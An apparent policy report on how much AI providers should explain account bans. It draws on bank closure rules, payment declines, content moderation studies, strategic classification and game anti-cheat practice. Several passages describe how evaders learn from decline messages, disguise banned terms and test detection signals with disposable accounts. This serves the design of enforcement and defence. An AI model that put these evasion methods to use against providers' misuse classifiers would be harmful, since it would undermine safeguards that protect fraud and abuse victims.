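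After a generic decline, Stripe's standard advice is for customers to contact the bank that issued their card. The bank can check who is calling before it explains the decline, so the real cardholder can learn more than a thief would. This works only if the bank made the decision. If Stripe or the shop blocked the payment, the bank may not know why. People who use an AI model through another company's app could also struggle to get an explanation for a block if neither the developer nor the model's provider thinks it should give one.

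#### Learning from the replies

Criminals study decline messages. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* describes people who buy stolen card numbers, use scripts to try many of them on a shop's website, and use the banks' responses to find out which cards still work. They then spend the money or resell the working numbers. A decline can be nearly as useful to them as a successful payment. Stripe's *What is card testing fraud?* warns that a decline with a specific reason also confirms that a card is real, and that people who test cards by hand use the decline codes to adjust the details they enter. Clover, another payment company, gives the example of a decline that reveals a mismatched address in *Protect Ecommerce merchants from card testing fraud*.

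Some replies that Stripe considers safe to show customers also help criminals. If a shop tells a customer that the security code is wrong, an honest customer can fix a typo, but a card tester learns that the other details may be right. Stripe accepts this risk and limits the number of attempts. It recommends puzzles that are hard for scripts to solve, a login before payment, and caps on how many cards one account can add. A three-digit code has 1,000 possible values, so someone who gets five guesses has a one in 200 chance of finding it, even if the shop tells them each time that the code was wrong.

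Stripe says such restrictions can make card testing "impractical" with little effect on real customers, but it sells the tools it recommends and gives no failure rates alongside this advice. Still, the two payment companies agree that criminals learn from specific refusals, which is stronger evidence than AI providers have offered about suspension notices. The comparison with suspensions is imperfect because a card tester gets each answer within seconds and can try the next card without opening a new account.

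### What banks may say about suspicious transactions

Public federal regulations require banks in the United States to report a transaction of at least $5,000 to the government if they suspect, among other things, that the money comes from crime. A criminal who stays below $5,000 can still be reported, because banks may report smaller transactions voluntarily.

The bank must not reveal to the customer that the report exists. Many customers whose accounts are frozen or closed get no other explanation. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that opposes much financial regulation, quotes a customer who asked why an account was under review and was told, "We can't tell you that."

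In September 2026, regulators said banks could tell customers far more than this. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which the US Treasury's financial crime unit issued with four banking regulators, distinguishes the report from the facts behind it. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a suspicious transaction with the customer, and may say that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud. Both are allowed even if a knowledgeable customer could work out from the conversation that the bank had probably filed a report.

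The regulators keep the report itself secret because disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who write the reports. They offered no figures for these risks, but their rule covers only the report, so the bank can still describe the customer's conduct.

Banks had asked for this clarification in a 2025 consultation. Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to your customers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls banks' messages to customers "typically minimalist" and suggests banks remove needlessly restrictive wording from their closure letters. Some banks had apparently responded to a legal duty to hide one fact by withholding nearly everything, perhaps because an employee who says nothing can't break the rule by accident. However, the statement doesn't require banks to explain more, and it is too soon to know whether they will.

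Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also makes tipping off an offence, but only if disclosing that someone has made a report is likely to prejudice an investigation. The offence applies to people who work for banks and other regulated businesses. A bank employee may not know whether an investigation exists, which is another reason to say as little as possible.

### Account closures in the UK

British banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, about ten times as many as in 2016–17, according to figures from a freedom of information request reported in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* (O'Donnell, 2026). The banks cited financial crime in most cases.

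Customers who think a closure was unfair can complain to their bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial companies. It received 3,858 complaints about closed accounts in the year to spring 2024, 44% more than the year before, according to The Week's *What to do if you are 'debanked' as complaints soar*. Banks closed about 408,000 accounts in roughly the same period, so fewer than 1% of closures led to a complaint to the ombudsman.

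The ombudsman sided with the customer in 36% of its rulings, up from less than 30% over the previous three years, according to a news report reposted by Today in the Markets. Anthropic overturned 10.6% of appealed bans in the first half of 2026, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The ombudsman hears only disputes that customers have already raised with the bank, and it can uphold a complaint because the bank gave too little notice, even if the bank had good grounds for closing the account.

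Under the older rules, a bank doesn't have to tell customers why it closed their accounts, but it does have to tell the ombudsman. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures* asks banks for a clear explanation, the evidence for it and any relevant internal policies. In one decision, *DRN-5812064*, NatWest had closed two accounts belonging to a customer, Mr Y, with immediate effect. He said that a condition compelled him to open and close bank accounts, that he needed one of the closed accounts to receive state benefits, and that NatWest had discriminated against him. The ombudsman, Rebecca Hardman, read NatWest's reasons in confidence, decided that they were too sensitive to share with Mr Y, and ruled that the closure was fair.

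Someone independent had therefore checked the bank's reasons without disclosing them. Neither Sungat nor Madbaron got such a check from OpenAI. But Mr Y couldn't correct any factual mistakes in the confidential material, and Hardman couldn't know how Mr Y would have responded to it. Confidential review works well for testing whether the stated evidence justifies a closure, but less well for testing whether that evidence is true.

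#### The rules since April 2026

HM Treasury's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* normally require a bank to give 90 days' notice before it closes an account. The bank must also give reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, and explain how to complain. The rules apply to contracts that customers sign on or after 28 April 2026. The Treasury introduced them because it had evidence that customers were unlikely to understand why they had lost their accounts.

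The regulations contain two sets of exceptions. In some cases the bank can close the account at once but still has to explain why. These include customers who harass its staff and customers who gave false information that got them the account. In other cases the bank doesn't have to send a notice at all:

- it can't complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires
- it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use its services in connection with a serious crime
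- it reasonably believes that the customer's business involves an offence and uses the account for it
- immigration law or an official order requires it to close the account

Any other law that conflicts with the duty to explain, such as the ban on tipping off, also takes priority. The exception for serious crime is easier to use than the Treasury first intended. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), an earlier draft required the bank to have a reasonable belief, a higher standard than suspicion. Financial companies objected that this standard would be too hard to meet, and the Treasury agreed.

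These exceptions may cover a large share of closures, since banks attribute most closures to financial crime. A bank could give no explanation to a customer it wrongly suspects of fraud, yet it would send a detailed letter to one whose account it considers unprofitable. The exceptions protect investigations, but they exclude many of the customers who would most want to answer an accusation.

The Treasury expects the changes to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years, mainly for updating policies and systems. That would be about £17 per closure if closures stayed at the 2025 level. The Treasury also expects customers to have a better experience when they lose an account, but it did not put a monetary value on this benefit. Because the new rules require 90 days' notice and the contracts they cover began only in April, few closures under them can have run their full course, so it is too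 early to say whether the explanations help customers or criminals.

### What carries over to AI accounts

The hidden text on the hotel's website is the closest of these examples to a prompt that breaks a provider's rules. The text itself was the violation, and the owner already had a copy, so Google could quote it as evidence without disclosing how it had found it. The American bank regulators similarly let banks discuss a customer's own transactions. Both precedents support telling AI users which request led to a ban, if the provider can identify one.

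The two cases differ in whether the recipient can fix the problem. The hotel could delete the text, after which its page was harmless and Google had good reason to restore it. A user who asked for a phishing email and received one can't undo that by deleting the conversation, so the provider has to decide whether to believe a promise to stop. The comparison with Google works better for a developer whose app keeps sending forbidden requests, because the developer can fix the app.

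A payment card that links a group of accounts is more like a trap address, because an evader who learns about it can replace it and carry on. But a bulk mailer can clean up its list without knowing where the traps are. An innocent user whose card matches a scammer's has nothing to fix, and can't explain the match without being told about it. Spamhaus' practice is therefore a good argument for hiding such signals from people who broke the rules, but a much weaker one for hiding them from people who say they didn't.

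Where a new AI account costs almost as little as sending another spam message, a provider may gain more from limiting attempts, as Stripe advises for card payments, than from withholding reasons. An AI provider that knows only a user's email address can also be less sure than a bank that it is giving an explanation to the right person, because banks know who their customers are.

Banks can also send disputes to an outside reviewer who sees the evidence. If AI users complained to an outside body as often as British bank customers do, Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would have produced about 108,000 cases, compared with fewer than 4,000 a year for closed bank accounts. The real number would depend on how many bans fell on accounts created in bulk, whose owners would probably not complain.

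A provider that has reported a user to the police could follow the American banking rule and describe the conduct without mentioning the report. A suspicious payment is usually over by the time the bank discusses it, and the same approach seems reasonable for a fraud that has already happened. It is riskier for a planned attack, which the police may still be trying to prevent.

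## Evidence from content moderation on how users respond to reasons

Companies that block spammers or suspicious payments seldom publish what happens after they explain a decision. Researchers have had better access to social media, where they can follow a user after a moderator removes a post or sends a warning and count later violations. Several studies support the claim that giving users reasons helps them comply, though the effects are often small. The evidence on evasion is much weaker because nearly all the studies count only the violations that a moderator or classifier caught, so a user who learns to hide violations looks the same as one who stops.

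### Experiments with rules and warnings

The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly choose who gets a message. Any later difference between the groups is then probably due to the message, not to the kind of people who received it.

Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, described an experiment with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit community that then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, the team displayed the community's rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Displaying the rules made a newcomer's comment 8 percentage points more likely to comply, and newcomers wrote 70% more comments on average.

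The two effects change the number of violations in opposite directions. In the month before the experiment, moderators removed about 52% of newcomers' comments. At that rate, 100 comments would contain 52 violations. With the rules displayed, there would be 170 comments, and 75 violations if 44% of them broke a rule. Matias acknowledged that total removals may have risen. He also couldn't tell whether the rules changed how people behaved or which people chose to comment.

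Everyone could read these rules before commenting, and nobody received a reason for an individual decision. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested something closer to a suspension notice in *Short of Suspension*. In the summer of 2020 they identified 27 users whom Twitter had just suspended, and 4,327 of their followers who had used words from a list of hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets. They chose some of these followers at random and sent each a single public tweet warning that someone they followed had lost an account, apparently for hateful language, and that they could lose theirs too.

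Over the following week, the share of hateful tweets among those who got a warning fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 7%, a reduction of about 10%. Somebody who tweeted eight times a day would have posted about 3.5 hateful tweets that week instead of 3.9. Yildirim and colleagues found no lasting effect. They tried six wordings, but the differences between them were too small to be sure which worked best.

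The warnings came from accounts with about 100 followers, so an official warning from Twitter might have worked better or provoked a backlash that these didn't. Every warning contained both a reason and a threat, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Because the researchers counted words from a fixed list, a user who kept the insults but changed the spelling would have appeared to improve.

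General appeals to good behaviour seem to do less. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people an imitation social media feed. Some people first saw one of seven messages on topics such as social norms, empathy or reputation. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. But these participants hadn't broken a rule and had no account to lose, so the result is only weak evidence of what a suspended user would do.

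### Deleted and hidden comments on Facebook

The study that found the largest fall in violations did not use random assignment. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) instead used the thresholds in Facebook's own system. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. If it passed a higher one, Facebook deleted the comment and sent its author a warning.

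Facebook is much more likely to delete a comment that scores just above the deletion threshold than one that scores just below it, even though the two are almost the same. Comparing their authors' later behaviour, a method called regression discontinuity, therefore comes close to an experiment. The data covered 412 million comments that adults in the United States wrote between June and August 2022.

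First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the next week. Deletion reduced this by 0.12, or about half, and the reduction lasted for the 28 days of the study. People also wrote fewer comments at first, but that effect faded. Facebook also suspended repeat offenders for a day, and their violations fell by similar amounts, although those estimates are less certain.

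Hiding a comment, which brought no warning, had no significant effect on what its author did later. This doesn't show that the warning made deletion effective, because deletion differs from hiding in other ways too, and the study measured the two at different scores. In discussions with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced later violations by other people, who had received no warning and couldn't see that Facebook had deleted anything, so removing a provocative comment evidently has some effect by itself.

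The method also describes only borderline cases. An AI provider could use it to study security testers whose requests fall just above or below its threshold for a warning, but it would reveal little about an operator whose requests all score far above that threshold.

### What users do after an explanation

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) found, in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts, that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed than users who didn't. This correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the difference, because Reddit's volunteer moderators decide when to explain and may do so mainly for people who look likely to listen.

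The explanations were associated with better behaviour whether a person or a bot wrote them, according to the summary in *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a paper on Facebook's moderation of Arabic posts. A later study of Reddit, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), analysed 11.8 million removal explanations from 2021 to 2025. It found that users moderated by a bot were more likely to keep posting without further trouble than those who heard from a person or from an account shared by the moderators. A provider that bans millions of accounts may therefore be able to automate its explanations without making them less effective.

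Zhou and colleagues also found that longer and more elaborate explanations were associated with more repeat violations. The association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as an account that was too new to post. But for formatting problems, step-by-step reasoning was associated with fewer repeat violations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long justification signals that the matter is serious and makes people resentful. The association between longer explanations and repeat violations could also arise because moderators write more to people who have already caused trouble.

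These differences are small in practice because most users in the study didn't reoffend. Every case included some explanation, so the study can't show how users would have reacted without one. Zhou and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether the benefits in earlier research came from genuine compliance or from people getting around the rules.

Explanations also affect whether people stay. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again. Explanations may also affect onlookers. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) matched Reddit users who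 had seen somebody else's explanation with similar users who hadn't, and found that the onlookers later posted more. AI providers would get little of this benefit, since nobody else sees a suspension notice unless its recipient publishes it.

#### Fair treatment and repeat violations

Feeling fairly treated seems to reduce repeat violations, but only slightly. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, surveyed 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules on hate, abuse or self-harm in the previous month. About 22% broke a rule again within 90 days. People who thought the process had been fair were less likely to do so, but all the factors in the model together explained only 3% of the variation. The correlation between repeat violations and agreeing that Twitter had clearly explained its decision was −0.06, which corresponds to less than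 half of one percent of the variation.

About a third of the rule-breakers surveyed had thought their tweet was appropriate, nearly a fifth said they were defending themselves or somebody else, and a tenth had lost their temper. Only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. A quarter either believed Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure, even though Twitter had notified them all of a violation. Some people apparently don't take in a notice however specific it is, like the bulk mailers who ignored messages about bad addresses.

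People may not admit to malice in a survey, and only 5.6% of those who saw the invitation took part. Users whom Twitter had already banned couldn't take part. The design also shows only correlation, and people inclined to follow rules may be more likely to call a process fair. Katsaros and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment, by some of the same researchers, that avoids this problem. Users randomly chosen to receive a message about the platform's rules and procedures after a removal went on to break fewer rules than those who didn't receive it. That message was about enforcement in general, so the experiment doesn't show how much an explanation of the particular decision would add.

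### Evasion without any reasons

The clearest examples of evasion on social media involve people who were never given a reason. When Instagram stopped returning search results for some tags used to promote eating disorders, users invented new spellings. Georgia Tech researchers found 99 variations of one tag and 107 of another, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*. Posts with the new tags drew 15% more comments and 30% more likes than posts with the original tags. They also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often, as Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reported.

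The researchers concluded that Instagram's restrictions had been mostly ineffective, but they didn't directly attribute the extra likes and comments to the restrictions. People who look for a new tag may be more committed to begin with. Some of the variations were ordinary related words or foreign translations, which users might have chosen for other reasons. Users kept adapting, and by 2018 they were avoiding tags and other written clues altogether, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018).

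This happened without any explanation from Instagram, because users could tell from an empty page of search results which word it had blocked. They could also test a new spelling in seconds without risk, so secrecy about the reason could hardly have slowed them down, even with 16 possible causes as in the earlier example. An AI user who loses an account with every failed test is in a much harder position, and an explanation would help them more.

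TikTok users disguise words they only suspect the platform penalises. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives the example of users who write "le$bean" because they fear the platform suppresses videos containing the word "lesbian". These substitutes are called algospeak. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, cite interviews in which TikTok creators supplied 70 examples. Interviews like these show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or whether the disguises work.

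Withholding reasons therefore doesn't stop people from adapting, but giving reasons could still do harm. None of these studies included a comparison group that had received an explanation, and such a group might have adapted faster or found better disguises. The TikTok example also suggests that secrecy leads people who are doing nothing wrong to behave like evaders, which makes real evaders harder to pick out. Providers seldom mention this drawback. A developer who receives a vague "cyber abuse" warning might similarly start describing legitimate work in euphemisms, which a classifier could reasonably flag as suspicious.

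Fillies and colleagues tested seven language models on 700 disguised statements and found that heavier disguises generally made a statement harder to detect but also harder to understand. A chatbot has to understand a request to help with it, which limits how heavily a user can disguise one, although a capable model may well understand something that a simpler classifier misses.

### Silent restrictions and false theories

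A ban tells users that they were flagged. A platform can withhold even that by quietly showing an account's posts to fewer people, which users call shadowbanning. Users who don't notice the change can't learn from it.

When Facebook hid comments without telling the users who wrote them, those users neither broke fewer rules afterwards nor wrote less. If hiding had taught them to evade the classifier, their detected violations should have fallen. Hiding comments silently therefore seems not to have helped evaders, but it didn't improve behaviour either. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that hiding might have a stronger effect at a different threshold. A single hidden comment is also much easier to miss than a lasting drop in an account's audience.

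Creators who watch their view counts will notice such a drop and start guessing at the cause. Katsaros and colleagues cite research by Sarah Myers West on the "folk theories" people develop about moderation. Some users suspected that the process was designed to make them angry. Katsaros and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey in which many moderated users were unsure which of their posts had caused the decision. Danny Mekić could hardly have guessed that X's software had linked his post to child abuse material.

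Users' false theories about moderation are hard to correct because they can seem to work. Suppose an account restriction ends automatically after a week. Whatever the user changed during that week will seem to have solved the problem. A user who stopped writing "lesbian" would then have good reason to tell others to do the same.

Some measures on AI accounts could have this effect. According to an explanation that OpenAI has since deleted, a user's earlier risky requests can trigger extra safety checks on everything they ask. A user who doesn't know this may keep rewording a harmless question, even though the wording isn't the problem. Someone probing the system would also reword requests repeatedly.

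### Research on European statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act should make better evidence possible, because platforms now have to explain hundreds of millions of decisions. So far, researchers have mostly studied the public database of those decisions. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that platforms rarely fill in the field that links to the rule they applied. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) examines how well the database's categories match the rules in platforms' terms of service. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviews earlier work on the database, including a study in which language models added context that made decisions easier to understand.

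Making a statement easier to understand may not change what its recipient does next, and there appears to be no published study of how users' behaviour changes after they receive a statement of reasons under the Act. The experiments and surveys described above didn't involve users of AI chatbots, so applying their results to suspended ChatGPT or Claude users takes some guesswork.

### Why organised evaders may respond differently

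Theories about fair treatment assume that people care what a group thinks of them. Katsaros and colleagues explain that fair procedures matter partly because they signal inclusion in a community, and that people care more about the outcome when dealing with outsiders. Workers in a scam network's "Reception Team" have no reason to want OpenAI's approval. Even an honest user who talks to a chatbot alone may feel less attached to its provider than a regular on r/science feels to the other members.

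Threats also work less well on people with little to lose. The Twitter users in Yildirim and colleagues' experiment would have lost their followers and tweet history if suspended, whereas an operator with 5,000 interchangeable accounts loses little when one is banned.

Organised evaders would also have been hard to detect in these studies, which track accounts rather than people. Someone who abandons one account and opens another looks like a user who has stopped posting. Zhou and colleagues would probably classify a sharp drop in posting as self-censorship, even if the same person was posting more than ever under a new name.

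An average can hide evaders too. Suppose 1,000 people break a rule and 16 of them are determined to continue, matching the share in the Twitter survey who admitted to meaning harm. Without an explanation, moderators catch 22% of the other 984 breaking a rule again, and all 16 evaders. With an explanation, they catch 20% of the 984 and none of the evaders, who have learned to avoid detection. The number of people caught again falls from about 232 to 197. A study that counted detected violations would report a success, even though 16 of the roughly 36 people no longer caught were still breaking the rules.

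### An experiment that could measure both effects

An AI provider could learn much more by randomly varying what its notices contain. It could start with warnings and temporary suspensions, because a permanent ban leaves no later behaviour to observe. All recipients would learn which rule they had broken, and half would also learn which request had triggered the notice. The provider would otherwise treat both groups the same. This design avoids a problem that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues raise about experiments on moderation itself, which have to leave some harmful content up for comparison.

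The provider would then need a second way to find violations, independent of the system evaders were trying to beat. Reviewers who didn't know which notice a user had received could check a random sample of later activity, including unflagged activity.

| | Reviewers find a violation | Reviewers find no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **The detection system flags the activity** | The user is still breaking the rule and getting caught | The flag is probably a false positive |
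| **The detection system doesn't flag it** | The user is evading detection, or the system missed the violation by chance | The user is complying |

Violations missed by chance should be about equally common in both groups, so if users who received the detailed notice had more unflagged violations, the notice had probably helped some of them evade detection. If they had fewer violations, both flagged and unflagged, it had helped them comply. The provider could also compare how many wrongly flagged users won their appeals, and how many people gave up permitted work, as some reverse engineers may have done.

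The provider would need about 6,500 ordinary users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in repeat violations from 22% to 20%. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in half a year, so a large provider could probably find that many easily.

There are too few organised evaders for this design. If a provider knows of 50 operators, each group would contain 25. If half of the operators given vague notices returned undetected, about 85% of those given detailed notices would have to do the same for the experiment to reliably show a difference. The provider would also have to assign all of an operator's accounts to the same group, or the operator could compare the two kinds of notice. If one recipient posted a detailed notice online, operators in the other group could read it.

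It would make more sense to randomise the signals instead of the operators. A provider could take 20 detection signals that it expected to retire soon, disclose ten at random in its notices, and keep the rest secret. It could then measure how much sooner the disclosed signals stopped catching accounts. Notices that spread online wouldn't spoil this comparison, because their spread is part of the harm the provider wants to measure. However, 20 signals is a small sample, and an operator who reacted to one disclosed signal by changing everything would also evade the secret ones, which would hide the effect of disclosure.

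In the experiment with ordinary users, a notice that mentions only the rule might breach Article 17 where it applies in the EU, so the provider would have to run that comparison elsewhere. The experiment would also intrude on users' privacy, because reviewers would have to read conversations that no system had flagged. Asking users for consent would protect their privacy, but the evaders would presumably refuse.

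## Ways to give part of the reason, and what each protects

No AI provider has published such an experiment, so providers write their notices without knowing how many evaders a detailed reason would help. Supporters of partial disclosure think providers can still act sensibly, because innocent users and evaders mostly need different facts. For example, quoting the security tester's request lets the tester appeal, and a fraud ring learns little if the provider doesn't mention the payment card that linked the ring's accounts.

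The argument is weaker when a wrongly flagged user and a scammer need the same fact. A family whose card also appears on a scammer's account, for instance, needs to know about the card as much as the scammer does. The schemes below differ mostly in how they treat people like this family.

### Why some information can beat all or none

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gave this view a mathematical basis. It extends the model of a bank and its loan applicants that Ghalme and colleagues had used to compare a public rule with a hidden one. In the extended model, the bank can also partly disclose its rule by naming several possible rules and truthfully saying that the real one is among them.

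A simplified version of one of their examples shows why this can help. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and faking the right paperwork costs 0.75. If the bank publishes its rule, an unqualified applicant can fake the paperwork and come out 0.25 ahead. But suppose the applicant knows only that the bank uses one of two equally likely rules, and that the fake would satisfy just one of them. The expected benefit of faking is then 0.5, which is less than the cost, so the applicant doesn't do it. Qualified applicants already meet the real rule and still get their loans.

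Complete secrecy would also have stopped the faking, but it can disadvantage qualified people who need to prepare. Cohen and colleagues mention a technology firm that might tell candidates to expect interview questions about lists and binary trees, two standard ways of organising data. That hint would let a competent programmer revise both in an evening, but somebody who can't program would need the actual questions to pass.

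Secrecy can also leave honest people acting on old information. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who guess a hidden rule by averaging past rules, with less weight on older ones. In some of the worst cases, the decision-maker makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a public rule, where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people's memories are longer. At γ = 0.9, the decision-maker makes ten times as many. Reverse engineers who rely on old forum posts about bans would make a similar error if OpenAI has since changed its classifier.

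These results show what is possible under demanding conditions. Cohen and colleagues assume that the bank knows how hard faking is and what applicants believe, but a provider facing an unknown fraud ring knows neither. They also proved that, even with this knowledge, working out the best amount to disclose can take an impractical amount of computation. Partial secrecy may also become less effective over time. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) models people who keep testing a classifier, share each result and update their beliefs about which rule it follows, much as a group with thousands of accounts could.

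### Describing the conduct but not the detection

The simplest scheme divides the reason by level of detail. The provider names the rule and describes what the user did, but withholds the signal and the threshold. Article 17 requires roughly this, and Google did much the same when it quoted hidden text to website owners.

The scheme fails when software wrongly infers the conduct from a technical trace. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, bans players whose computers appear to run cheating software. According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, the company doesn't disclose which programs it looks for, because disclosure would benefit only cheat makers. Valve once wrongly banned more than 12,000 players when Steam updated some of a *Call of Duty* game's files after the game had loaded them.

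A notice that named the conduct would have told these players that they had cheated, and they could only have denied it. Naming the signal, a changed file, would have pointed to the mistake. Valve reversed the bans and gave each player a free game, plus a copy for a friend. Valve's *Anti-cheat and Game Bans* advises other developers to explain bans clearly to players, but even a clear explanation of the conduct would have been wrong here.

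The family with the shared card has the same problem. A provider could compromise by naming only the category of signal, such as "payment details". The family would then know to check its cards, but evaders would benefit too. In the earlier example with 16 possible causes, naming one of four categories cut the evader's work from four tests to two. The compromise therefore makes most sense where accounts are expensive enough for two tests to deter an evader.

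### Telling some users more than others

A provider could instead give fuller reasons to people it has grounds to trust. Anthropic and OpenAI already use this kind of distinction to decide what their models may do for different security professionals.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the classifiers that would otherwise interrupt work such as malware analysis. Applicants verify who they are, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security measures. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, of which individuals can get only Defense Access. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access. Anthropic's approval email to one applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lists basic penetration testing and bug hunting among the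 activities it would no longer block by default on that account.

OpenAI began a similar pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone fixing software or someone attacking it. Knowing the user's identity helps to distinguish the two. OpenAI said in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

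Neither company promises in these documents to give verified users better explanations, but the same principle could apply to suspension notices. A provider that already knew a researcher's name and line of work could tell them which part of a request its classifier had flagged. The researcher could then explain that part or handle it with other tools. An evader would have to pass the identity check to get the same detail. The provider could also make verified users promise not to publish their notices.

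Confidentiality promises help less than they seem to. In the earlier example with 500 recipients, a leak was almost certain. Even if a promise cut each person's chance of leaking the notice from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak would still be 39%.

Verification also leaves people out. Anthropic may turn down organisations that it can't verify, that work mainly outside defence, or that mostly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. A hobbyist who takes apart a television may not think to apply until after a first ban. Partial information can widen such gaps, because people learn about a hidden rule partly from others like themselves. Cohen and colleagues cite research in which unequal access to other people's results led to unfair outcomes between groups. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) examines the same concern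 when the decision-maker controls how much it reveals.

A provider can vary how much it explains by type of offence, which requires no identity checks. It could fully explain bans for spam or account sharing and say almost nothing about bans for work on biological weapons. This keeps the most secrecy where the danger is greatest, but it would give the least help to people wrongly accused of the worst offences, such as the Instagram users who told the Oversight Board that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child abuse material.

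### Delaying the ban or the reason

Online game companies have the most experience with delay. Riot Games, which makes *Valorant* and *League of Legends*, often detects a cheater at once but waits before banning the account. In the post *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez explained that immediate bans would let cheat sellers quickly test a change to their program by opening a new account and seeing whether it survived. Chavez wrote that delay slows this testing and keeps detection methods useful for longer.

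In *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, Riot's Koskinas mentions a monthly wave in which the company bans many accounts together. A cheater caught in a wave can't tell from its date which of their games in the past weeks led to the ban. But cheat sellers usually update their programs within a few days of a mass ban, according to *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), a study of cheat detection in shooting games.

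Riot keeps the delay before a ban short. In 2024, the median *Valorant* cheater finished six games before being banned. Koskinas (posting as mirageofpenguins) reported in */dev* that the figure for *League of Legends* had fallen from more than 45 games to fewer than ten after Riot added Vanguard to the game, and that most of the remaining delay was deliberate.

Other players lose those games to cheaters, and some may start cheating themselves. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) makes that argument in its title. It estimated that cheaters had cheated for an average of four days before the ban, counting only those whose starting date could be inferred from their play. Riot planned to restore the ranking points that players lost to a banned cheater, but an AI provider that let a scam run for another month couldn't restore the victims' savings.

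Innocent users gain nothing directly from a delayed ban, and they have to remember further back when they appeal. Riot says this affects few people, and that fewer than one in 10,000 *League of Legends* bans are what it calls real false positives. It counts stolen accounts separately. In *Valorant*, Riot eventually reverses 4% of cheating bans because someone else had taken over the account. At that rate, about 144,000 of the 3.6 million bans in four years would have fallen on people whose accounts someone else had used to cheat.

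An AI provider could also ban the account at once, name the rule, and send the rest of the explanation later, say in 60 days, after replacing the signal that flagged the account. The evader would then learn about a detection method that no longer worked. But an innocent developer couldn't answer the accusation for two months, and Article 17 wouldn't allow the delay where it applies. The delayed explanation could still help people who want their records corrected, and would let researchers check old decisions, but it would come too late for a business that had already moved its product to another model.

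### Giving an independent person the whole file

Courts have a longer history of withholding evidence from the accused while trying to keep the procedure fair. Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent people in hearings those people can't attend. Once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they generally aren't allowed to discuss it with the person they represent. An advocate may know that a witness saw the suspect at a certain meeting but be unable to ask the suspect where they were that day.

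In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights examined this system in the cases of men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. It held that a special advocate was useful only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. The court accepted the procedure where the government had disclosed specifics, such as meetings with named suspects on stated dates. It found a violation in the case of a man who knew the government was relying on large sums in his bank account but hadn't seen the evidence that supposedly linked the money to terrorism.

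That man is in a similar position to the family. A provider that says "we have linked your account to fraud" discloses the accusation without saying what the link is, which is the only part the family could dispute.

The Court of Justice of the European Union set a similar minimum in *ZZ* (2013), a case about a French-Algerian man whom Britain had refused to let back in. National authorities could withhold evidence to protect state security, but they had to tell him the essence of the grounds. The minimum depends on what is at stake. In *Haralambous* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that people challenging a search warrant had no right to a minimum amount of the secret material. Losing an AI account is usually less serious than detention or exile, so these cases don't entitle banned users to a summary, but they show how specific a summary has to be to be useful.

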